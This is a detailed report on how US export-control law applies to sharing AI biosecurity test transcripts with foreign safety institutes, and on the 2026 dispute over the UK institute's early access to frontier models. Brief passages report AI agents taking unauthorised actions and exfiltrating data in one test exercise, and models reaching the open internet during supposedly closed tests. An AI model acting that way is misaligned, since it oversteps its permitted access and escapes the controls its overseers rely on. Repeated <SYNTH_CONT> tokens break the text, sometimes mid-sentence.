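Under the EAR, the developer can send the transcript to Britain and Japan without a license because both belong to the Australia Group. It needs a license for Singapore and Kenya. Singapore is in the favoured Country Group A:6, but this control depends on Australia Group membership. The developer might be able to use License Exception GOV, which covers some exports to cooperating governments, but only if the institute's work meets the exception's conditions.

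If the developer had to apply, it would have a reasonable chance of approval. BIS considers these applications case by case and denies them if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It looks at the purpose of the export, the importing country's record on weapons proliferation, and whether the recipient can store the material securely. A government institute that tests models for safety should do well on the first factor but might find it harder to show that its computers are secure.

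Now suppose the explanation is about ricin instead. The developer would need a license for all four countries.

If the model has described an agent modified for military use, the transcript would instead fall under ITAR, and the developer would need State Department approval for every recipient. ITAR has exemptions for some exports to Britain, Australia and Canada, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents. The developer would therefore need approval to share the transcript with either AISI or Kenya's institute, though Britain's alliance with the United States would probably make approval for AISI easier to get.

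| Recipient | A listed pathogen (EAR) | Ricin (EAR) | An agent modified for military use (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No license | License | State Department approval |
| Japan | No license | License | State Department approval |
| Singapore | License, unless an exception applies | License | State Department approval |
| Kenya | License, unless an exception applies | License | State Department approval |

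The developer could avoid most of this by sending all four institutes the model's scores and a short description of what it could do. That might be enough for an institute that only wants to know how the model performed, but one that wants to check the developer's grading would need the transcript. AISI could instead question the model, but an accurate answer sent from the developer's servers to London would raise the same export-control question as the email.

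### What US persons may assist

The rules on test records concern information that leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. BIS also restricts the help that "US persons" can give with certain weapons, and these restrictions can apply even when nothing is exported. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American on AISI's staff in London is a US person, and so is a British tester visiting San Francisco.

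eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* sets out the current rule. A US person needs a license to "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that work. An older version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 744.6*, covered only services that the person knew would "directly assist" it. BIS rewrote the section in January 2021, and the present wording is considerably broader. No license exception applies to it.

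The restrictions on other weapons depend on the country. The nuclear restriction doesn't apply to work in or by 22 listed countries, which include Britain and Japan but not Singapore or Kenya. The missile restriction covers only countries that BIS considers a particular concern.

Read very literally, the rule on biological weapons might seem to cover an American tester who gets a model to describe how to build a weapon, since this could count as assisting in its design. Bloomfield and colleagues say it should not count, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. But BIS hasn't confirmed this, and Bloomfield and colleagues worry that researchers who fear prison will avoid legitimate work.

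The rule very likely does not cover safety tests, because it forbids support for someone's actual work on a weapon, and nobody in a safety test is working on one. The licensing policy supports this reading. BIS denies applications if the support would make a "material contribution" to that work, and a transcript that stays in a secure laboratory makes none.

The opposite reading, that asking a model about a biological weapon counts as support, would also require CAISI's own staff to get licenses from BIS, which belongs to the same department. The section exempts federal employees from its restrictions on helping foreign military intelligence, but not from those on biological weapons. It's hard to believe that BIS intended to require these licenses.

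### Whether the rules discourage testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls may increase the risk of biological attacks by hindering safety testing. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and a single round of testing can involve several of them and require permission from more than one agency. Approval can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. A developer might therefore delay its model, leave out foreign experts, test less, or break the law. The same problem can recur after the tests, when the developer discusses fixes to the safeguards with foreign experts.

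The argument is strongest for information under ITAR and for experts from outside the Australia Group. It's weaker for AISI's ordinary biological tests, because the EAR require no license to send most pathogen information to Britain. The paper also acknowledges that the State Department, like BIS, can issue licenses lasting several years, so a developer that expects to work with AISI for that long could apply once, well before the next model is ready.

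There is little public evidence of how often the rules have stopped a test. The article cites OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were a "roadblock" to safety testing, which shows that at least one large developer considers the problem serious. But it doesn't identify any test that a developer cancelled or any expert that a developer turned away, and OpenAI and AISI still worked together on biological safeguards throughout the summer of 2025. The article recommends guidance and new exemptions for good-faith testing, which would require little of the government even if the problem is modest.

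But they also describe how export controls can give developers a reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may itself have made an illegal export. Just Security adds that a developer wouldn't automatically escape civil liability just because a user had jailbroken the model.

How much this pushes developers to test depends on whether they expect enforcement. Neither article mentions a developer that the government has penalized for a model's answers. Testing also creates a record of what the developer knew. If a developer sees its model explain how to make a controlled toxin and releases the model anyway without better safeguards, it will find it harder to deny that the violation was willful, and therefore criminal. A cynical company might decide that it's safer not to test, but it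 would still be liable for civil penalties, and AISI or anyone else with access to the model might find the same answer.

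## Foreign nationals and onward sharing

If a developer shows controlled information to AISI's testers, even at its own office in San Francisco, US law treats this as an export to Britain, which may require a license. The information remains subject to US export controls after AISI takes it to Britain, so AISI may need US permission to show it to a colleague from a third country or pass it to another institute.

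BIS's *Part 734* treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This can happen without anyone handing over a document. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance glossary, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

Many deemed exports need no license. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a developer needs a license to share information with a foreign national in the US only if it would need one to send the same information to that person's country. If a developer could email a file to London without a license, it can generally show that file to a British visitor in San Francisco without one.

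### Who counts as a foreign person

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the rule covers visiting scholars, technical experts, military personnel and diplomats, so official status does not exempt them.

BIS's definition of a foreign person also includes foreign governments and their agencies, so AISI would be a foreign person even if it staffed a California office entirely with Americans. Showing a document to one of those employees could still count as releasing it to a foreign person, because she would be reading it on AISI's behalf. A developer could argue that the release is only to an American, but relying on that argument would be risky.

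The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, another compliance guide, says a permanent resident who works for a foreign government isn't a US person, but the EAR's definition of a foreign person has no such rule for individuals. ITAR is more explicit about institutions. Under the text CustomsMobile reproduces, giving controlled material to a foreign embassy or one of its agencies in the United States is an export.

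### Which nationality counts

The EAR use a person's most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR includes every country where the person is or has been a citizen, or is currently a permanent resident. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* applies the same ITAR test to releases outside the United States.

The State Department has proposed to stop counting former citizenships, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended* reports. The department doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal by June 2026, when ITAR still contained a sentence about nationality that the proposal would have removed.

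The EAR's test is simpler, but BIS has sometimes applied it flexibly. *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2013) concerned people who were Canadian from birth, had later acquired a second citizenship, and had passed a Canadian government security assessment. Under the usual "most recent country" test, they would have been treated as nationals of the second country, but BIS treated them as Canadian. It described the test as a general policy that didn't settle every case.

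BIS wrote that approach into the regulation in 2016, without the flexible language. On its *Deemed exports* page, BIS still offers to decide uncertain cases by looking at a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. But the page cites a section number that BIS has since replaced, so an employer should probably ask BIS before relying on it.

### Four people

#### A British official seconded to CAISI

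Suppose a British official who has never had another nationality spends a year working at CAISI on a temporary visa. She is a foreign person, and both sets of rules treat a release to her as an export to Britain.

A developer that sends a transcript to CAISI isn't exporting it, because CAISI is a US agency and the transcript stays inside the United States. If CAISI then shows the transcript to a British national working with its team, CAISI makes a deemed export. If she is in the room when the developer briefs the team, the developer makes the deemed export itself. If she later emails the transcript to her old colleagues in London, that is a separate, ordinary export. Most of this material needs no license for Britain.

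ITAR is more permissive about work inside the US government. Under eCFR's *§ 126.4 Transfers by or for the United States Government*, an American agency needs no license for transfers it makes for official US government use. This might cover showing her military information for a CAISI test, although her position as a British official makes that less certain. It wouldn't obviously cover sending the same information to AISI for AISI's own purposes.

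#### A Canadian preparing material for AISI

If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco compiles a developer's test records for AISI, the developer has to consider both the deemed export to Canada when it shows her the records and the actual export to Britain when it sends them. A license for the export to Britain doesn't automatically cover showing her the records.

Neither export needs a license if the records explain how to produce a listed pathogen, because both countries belong to the Australia Group, but both need one if the records explain how to produce ricin. The developer might then need the license for her before she runs the model, since it could first give the answer while she is running it.

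BIS accepts only one foreign person per application, so a developer with six foreign biologists on a ricin test might have to file six. Each application must include the person's passport, visa and résumé, a detailed account of their work, and the company's plan for keeping the information from unauthorized staff. BIS's policy is to approve these applications if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the license conditions. Those conditions normally include an annual report on the person's immigration and job status.

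If the Canadian gets a green card, the developer no longer needs a license to show her anything, but it would still need one to send the ricin records to AISI.

#### An Indian national on AISI's staff

If AISI shows US-controlled technology to an Indian analyst on its London staff, BIS treats this as sending the technology to India. This is called a "deemed reexport", the equivalent of a deemed export when the sharing happens outside the United States.

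For a listed pathogen this shouldn't matter much, because India belongs to the Australia Group. It matters more for nuclear technology, because Britain belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and India doesn't. AISI could therefore lawfully have a document that would generally need a license for India. AISI would then have to use one of BIS's exemptions for employees or apply for a license.

If she became a permanent resident of Britain after acquiring her Indian citizenship, BIS would normally treat her as British, so showing her the document in London wouldn't be a deemed reexport. Under ITAR, her Indian citizenship would still count.

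#### A dual national

Another member of AISI's team was born a Chinese citizen and later became British. The EAR treat her only as British, as Export Law Blog explains using almost the same example. Even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship decades ago, ITAR treats a release to her as an export to both Britain and China, which is under a US arms embargo.

The EAR's test can also produce odd results. If a lifelong British citizen became a permanent resident of Singapore and then returned to work for AISI, BIS's general policy would treat him as Singaporean. He would be harder to clear for pathogen information than his Chinese-born colleague.

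### Information that has already reached London

Because American-origin technology stays subject to the EAR abroad, three kinds of sharing can raise a new license question once AISI has it:

- Sending it to another foreign country is a reexport.
- Showing it to a third-country national is a deemed reexport.
- Passing it to another organisation in Britain, or changing what it is for, is an "in-country transfer".

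Most of what AISI receives is EAR99, which it can generally share across the testing network without a license.

If the developer needed a license to send the information to AISI, AISI has to be more careful about passing it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its standard license condition when it revised the definitions in 2016. The recipient may not send the item on unless a US license covers the transfer, an exception or other authorization applies, or the new recipient and use wouldn't need a license. BIS explained that approving one use of an item doesn't approve every other use in the same country. AISI might therefore need permission to give a ricin transcript to another British government laboratory.

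AISI would normally be responsible for getting permission for its own onward sharing. A British law requiring AISI to share the information wouldn't excuse it, because complying with foreign law doesn't relieve anyone of their duties under the EAR. The US would probably find it awkward to penalize an allied government's laboratory, but it could refuse later licenses, and developers might stop sending AISI sensitive material.

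#### Reports that AISI writes itself

AISI's own reports are harder to classify. A transcript from a model on an American server is probably American-origin technology, but a British virologist's notes on the transcript may be British technology that draws on it.

For most destinations, including Singapore and Kenya, the EAR don't cover foreign technology if the controlled American technology it draws on makes up 25% or less of its value. AISI would have to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this exclusion. It would also have to put a price on the American part, which is hard to do for one transcript in a safety report. The rule works better for technology that companies buy and sell. BIS might also object if AISI included a complete production method in a long British report and called it a small fraction of the whole.

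#### Encrypted copies

AISI could store a suitably encrypted copy on a server in Singapore without making a reexport. The information has to be unclassified and end-to-end encrypted, and AISI can't deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. But BIS's rule on passwords also covers decryption keys, so AISI couldn't avoid a license requirement by sending the key to Singapore's institute separately.

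### When AISI can share with its own employees

BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* lets an organisation outside the United States share controlled technology with many of its foreign staff. The organisation must be allowed to have the technology in the first place. It can then use any of these provisions:

| Provision | Who it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph (a) | Anyone whose most recent country could receive the technology without a license or under an exception | The organisation must know which country that is |
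| Paragraph (b) | Permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of A:5 countries | The release must happen in an A:5 country or the United States |
| Paragraph (c) | Permanent and regular employees of other nationalities | The organisation must have procedures against diversion and meet one of six further conditions |

A security clearance from the host government satisfies the further condition in paragraph (c). An organisation can instead screen the employee, have them sign a non-disclosure agreement, keep records for at least five years, and show those records to BIS on request. A British government body might be reluctant to show BIS its personnel files, so it would probably prefer a clearance.

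The screening checks for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a home there. An employee who visits her grandparents in China every year might raise a presumption of risk, though BIS can decide otherwise.

A permanent and regular employee is someone the organisation employs for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time and exclusively for the organisation. In 2016, two commenters asked BIS to drop the one-year requirement, but BIS kept it to reduce the risk of diversion. A visiting researcher on a six-month fellowship would not qualify. An official on loan from Kenya's institute might not qualify either if Kenya remained her employer.

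These provisions can make AISI's position easier than an American developer's. AISI could rely on paragraph (c) to show a Kenyan employee in London how to produce a listed pathogen. A San Francisco developer has no equivalent exemption and would generally need a deemed-export license to show its own Kenyan employee the same thing.

#### Whether a government body can use § 734.20

Section 734.20 covers releases by an "entity", a word that BIS's glossary doesn't define. The section's definition of a contract employee also refers to a "company", so someone could argue that BIS meant only businesses.

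The better reading is that AISI can use it. BIS's glossary elsewhere describes government departments and agencies as entities. BIS also explained in 2016 that it had created the exemptions to give EAR technology relief similar to that available under ITAR. The main ITAR provision it was following, eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, expressly covers a "foreign governmental entity". It would be strange if a government laboratory could share military information with its foreign staff under ITAR but not less sensitive information under the EAR.

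ITAR's relief is also limited. One part covers regular employees whose only nationalities are those of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, which excludes Indian, Kenyan and Singaporean staff. Another part covers dual nationals and people from any third country, with a clearance or screening, but only where domestic law, such as a ban on discriminating by nationality, prevents the employer from using the narrower exemption.

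### One report from San Francisco to Singapore

Suppose a developer writes a report on a helpful-only model. Most of it is scores and a description of the safeguards, but an appendix contains an accurate, unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen. The developer emails the report to AISI in London.

Nothing in the report needs a license for Britain, but where the report goes next also matters. The EAR treat an item passing through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. If the plan is for AISI simply to forward the report to Singapore, sending it to AISI may already be an export of the appendix to Singapore.

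AISI then gives the report to a Kenyan analyst on its team, which may be a deemed reexport. Paragraph (a) of § 734.20 generally doesn't exclude it, because sending the appendix to Kenya would need a license, and paragraph (b) doesn't because Kenya isn't in A:5. Paragraph (c) does if she is a permanent and regular employee, AISI has suitable procedures, she has a British security clearance, and she reads the report in Britain or another place the section allows. Taking the file to Nairobi on her laptop would be an actual reexport to Kenya.

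Finally, AISI wants to email the report to Singapore's institute. This is a reexport, and § 734.20 doesn't apply because the recipients don't work for AISI. AISI can include the appendix only if a US license or license exception covers sharing it with Singapore. Letting a Singaporean official read the appendix in London would require the same authorization, because that would be a deemed reexport to Singapore. AISI could also remove the appendix and send the rest.

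The answers change with the contents of the appendix:

| Contents | To AISI | To its Kenyan analyst | To Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | No license | No license | No license |
| Production of a listed pathogen | No license | No license if paragraph (c) applies | License, unless an exception applies |
| Production of ricin | License | No further license if paragraph (c) applies | License |
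| An agent modified for military use (ITAR) | State Department approval | No further approval if § 126.18 applies | State Department approval |

### Effects on staffing and joint tests

The clearest recorded effect of nationality rules on AI staff came from the June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees. There is much less evidence about government institutes. Neither the warnings from Bloomfield and colleagues nor Kim Myuhng-joo's remarks after the Seoul meeting included a specific case.

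This kind of effect could easily go unnoticed, because a manager who is unsure about a colleague's nationality can give a sensitive transcript to someone else without anyone having to apply for a license or cancel a test. This would do little harm on a large team, but it could weaken a test if only that colleague could tell whether the model's answer was right.

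## Government requests without a license requirement: the dispute over UK testing in 2026

A developer that ignores a license requirement risks fines, and its staff risk prison, but it can legally refuse a White House request not to share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly made such a request about AISI, which had already missed the chance to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch. No known license requirement prevented that test. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its order against Anthropic on June 30, and under the ordinary rules an American company can very likely let a British institute query its models without a license.

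### The executive order on early testing

The US government already had voluntary testing deals with the main developers. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set using classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers can give the US government access to a model for up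 to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and they can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order doesn't mention foreign governments. If AISI fits into the framework at all, it is probably as one of the other trusted partners, and it would come after the US government.

A further clause provides that nothing in the section on testing authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes this as a bar on mandatory licensing, which slightly overstates it. Officials can't cite the section as a source of licensing power, but the order preserves the authority agencies already have by law, including BIS's authority to require export licenses, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced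 couldn't sue on the basis of the word "voluntary".

Officials met technology leaders on August 4 to finalise the review process, which would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce them. So when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 four weeks later, outsiders had little idea what developers had agreed to.

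### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The administration was making requests before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

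OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 companies got the model at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI sent officials names and the officials gave feedback.

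OpenAI objected to this becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, global partners and others. The company went along with it because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI seems to have chosen to wait until officials were satisfied.

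### Mythos 5.1 and the request about British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that AISI hadn't been able to test the model first, although comparable American organisations had. The paper called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web.

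AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic's launch announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic didn't explain why AISI was left out.

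OpenAI was still sharing its models with AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release about a week ahead of the news about Mythos 5.1.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them (summarized in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official, whom Politico didn't name, said the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official also said the aim was to secure US systems before the models went to partners. Reuters repeated this point in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British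 Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

The White House was reportedly asking for US agencies to test models first, not for a ban on British testing. How much this matters to AISI depends on when the American testers finish. If they finish three weeks before launch, AISI still has time to look for problems that the developer can fix, but if they finish the night before, it loses its pre-release test. The request is also compatible with AISI's early work on GPT-6 Astra, since US agencies could have tested that model first.

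It isn't clear when the White House made the request. Politico treated the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to it, which is plausible, but neither company has confirmed this. There is even less evidence about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on September 22, two days before the story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts these launches as a second blow to AISI within a month. That conclusion seems to rest on the report of the request, which doesn't establish that either company kept these models from AISI.

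### The October reversal and the launches since

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The British government confirmed the outcome on the record the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access and that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports both remarks. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying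 for the outcome, while Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles, ministers and technology executives.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least September 1, so the disruption probably lasted longer.

AISI has tested at least one newer OpenAI model since. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Both Astra models broke into a realistic company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. It isn't clear whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. There doesn't appear to be any public confirmation that AISI has tested a new Anthropic model before launch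 since the reversal.

| Event | On the record | Still resting on unnamed sources or inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 launches to selected partners (June) | OpenAI: the government asked for this | Which White House offices asked, and why |
| AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office | Whether US agencies tested it first |
| AISI doesn't get Mythos 5.1 before launch (September) | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Anthropic's reason |
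| White House asks for US testing first (September) | Nobody | One US official and one British official |
| White House drops the request (October) | Narayan: AISI keeps its early access | What the US agreed to, and for how long |

### What the EU's cybersecurity agency received

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to The Next Web. The EU had lost an earlier offer of access to Mythos because of the June license order.

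ENISA's access was later and narrower than AISI's usually is, since AISI often sees models while the developer can still change them. ENISA could look for dangers in Mythos 5 or use it to find weaknesses in European systems, but it couldn't influence the launch.

No known license requirement applied to the use of either version in September, so export law doesn't explain why ENISA could have one and not the other. Anthropic may have been adding partners in stages, or US officials may have had views about which Europeans should get the newest model.

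### Whether the threat of a license order makes requests hard to refuse

Some critics think companies comply with these requests because they know what the Commerce Department can do to them if they refuse. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the US has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan quote both. Neither was talking about AISI, but their argument fits it fairly well.

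The timing of the GPT-5.6 request supports them. The request came less than two weeks after the order that took Anthropic's best models off the market. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a news article from that week, concluded that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all that voluntary". The day before the request became public, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler made a remark to Congress about the agency's tools for restricting models that was about as close to an open warning as an official is likely to give.

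Anthropic had more reason to worry than OpenAI, because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the June order. Anthropic could have challenged a new order in court, perhaps successfully, but it would have lost sales while it waited for a ruling.

Developers also have a financial reason to comply. A test by AISI gives a developer useful findings but no revenue, while a repeat of the June order would take its best models away from every customer. If Anthropic thought that refusing the White House carried a 5% chance of another 18-day shutdown, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 days of sales of those models. The 5% is invented, but a company could reasonably comply to avoid a risk like this even if no official had threatened it.

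A law-firm commentary on Mondaq made a milder version of the argument about the executive order itself. It predicted that the voluntary framework might be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Such pressure doesn't depend on export law, since a government has many ways to apply it.

There is also evidence against the claim, or at least a strong form of it. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to the source in Axios. So fear of a similar order can't be why OpenAI started cooperating, though it might be why it accepted tighter limits than it had expected. Anthropic was also involving officials before the order. Three days earlier, in its June 9 launch announcement, it wrote that it would deploy Mythos 5 "in collaboration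 with the US government".

Nobody has reported that an official mentioned a license order when making the September request, so the evidence that the request carried a hidden threat is circumstantial.

### Other explanations

#### Commercial choice

Anthropic might have left AISI out for business reasons. It had been through the June order and a legal fight with the Pentagon, and FedScoop reported that in September its new head of government relations was making some of her first public appearances in the role. Anthropic might have done the White House a favour to repair the relationship, even if it thought another license order very unlikely.

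Anthropic hasn't linked its decision to AISI's August incident report, which described Anthropic's models attacking real targets during a test. Some people might suspect that annoyance over the report played a part, but AISI also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

#### Security concerns

Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and every extra organisation with access adds some risk of a leak or an accident. AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs in its July exercise, and that its security team found out when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. An American official could fairly have asked whether AISI had fixed the problem before it received an even stronger model.

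The official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason, that the US should secure its own systems first. This makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because a delay gives American defenders time to patch them before more people can use the model to find them. But it's a better argument for delaying a public launch than for delaying a test by a close ally's government. AISI's findings could also help American defenders. In April, AISI found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

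Testers other than AISI had accidents too. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. If the worry was accidents in testing, it should have applied to American testers as well.

#### American testing first

US officials' own explanation was that the US tests American models first as a matter of policy. This is consistent with the executive order, under which the US government can get a model up to 30 days before other partners, and with the GPT-5.6 launch, when officials wanted all the relevant parts of the US government to test and approve the model.

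A US policy for "every new frontier model" fits the longer history less well. AISI and its American counterpart tested models jointly in 2024, and AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. If the US has had this policy, it probably adopted it quite recently.

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London think tank, expects the policy to last. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

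Unnamed British officials had a similar fear, telling the Financial Times that American AI companies might be turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office was more diplomatic in public, stressing that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The October reversal counts somewhat against McBride's forecast, although Narayan concedes part of McBride's point by being cautious about how long the access will last.

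Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about Britain's position. He called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a rule that puts CAISI first could give the stronger tester less time.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law of that kind would give a developer a good reason to turn down a White House request, but it wouldn't excuse the developer from a US license requirement.

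### How much export law explains

Export law probably didn't block AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. The US official described a policy of reviewing models first, Anthropic wrote of "coordinating" with the government, and the hold ended without any mention of a license. Outsiders can't rule out a secret order, however, because BIS can send "is informed" letters privately.

Export law also does little to explain why the White House made the request. The simplest explanation is that officials wanted American testing to come first because of a genuine security concern, and they could have wanted this even if BIS had no power over AI models.

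The possibility of another order helps explain why a developer would agree to a government request. Anthropic probably considered this, though perhaps it mattered no more than the company's wider relationship with the administration. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because it was cooperating before the June order and there is no confirmed case of it keeping a model from AISI.

Export law also had little to do with how the dispute ended. The British government asked for an exemption from a legal order in June and apparently didn't get one, but when it lobbied against an informal request in the autumn, it succeeded within weeks. AISI couldn't have solved the problem by helping Anthropic apply for a BIS license because, as far as anyone knows, none was required.

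## Legal routes for sharing, and proposals to widen them

Britain regained early access by lobbying, but lobbying can't replace a license when the law requires one. For example, a developer that wants to send Singapore's institute an accurate method for producing a listed pathogen needs to find a license exception, get a license in advance, or arrange the test so that nothing controlled leaves the United States.

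### License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV lets exporters send many controlled items to friendly governments without applying for a license. The full text is in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A foreign AI institute could use paragraph (c), on "cooperating governments", and parts of paragraph (b), on the US government.

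#### Which governments qualify

Cooperating governments are the national governments of countries in Country Group A:1, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. Group A:1 consists of the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The arrangement coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The governments of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia qualify, but Kenya's does not.

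The EU AI Office probably doesn't qualify either. An intergovernmental organisation qualifies only if every member is a cooperating government, and EU members Malta and Cyprus are not. Cyprus is missing from the list of Wassenaar members in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*. Section 740.11 gives the European Aviation Safety Agency as an example of a body that fails this test.

The exception covers all civilian and military agencies of a cooperating government. That should include AISI, and also Singapore's institute if it is legally part of the government. It might not include a university centre that the government pays to do the work.

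#### Which uses qualify

The exporter must consign the item to the agency for its official use within the territory of a cooperating government. A safety test that a government institute runs as part of its job fits the ordinary meaning of "official use." AISI could therefore use the material in London or Tokyo, but its staff couldn't take it to a workshop in Nairobi. Separate clauses cover military users, NATO, and embassies in a long list of countries.

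Bloomfield and colleagues describe the exception as covering only agencies that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. Paragraph (c) has no such condition, though an institute that checks whether models could help build biological weapons would probably meet it.

#### What the exception leaves out

Paragraph (c) excludes anything BIS controls for nuclear reasons, so a developer would still need a license to send Singapore a transcript on listed nuclear technology. It also excludes hacking tools, which have their own exception, and various encryption and military items.

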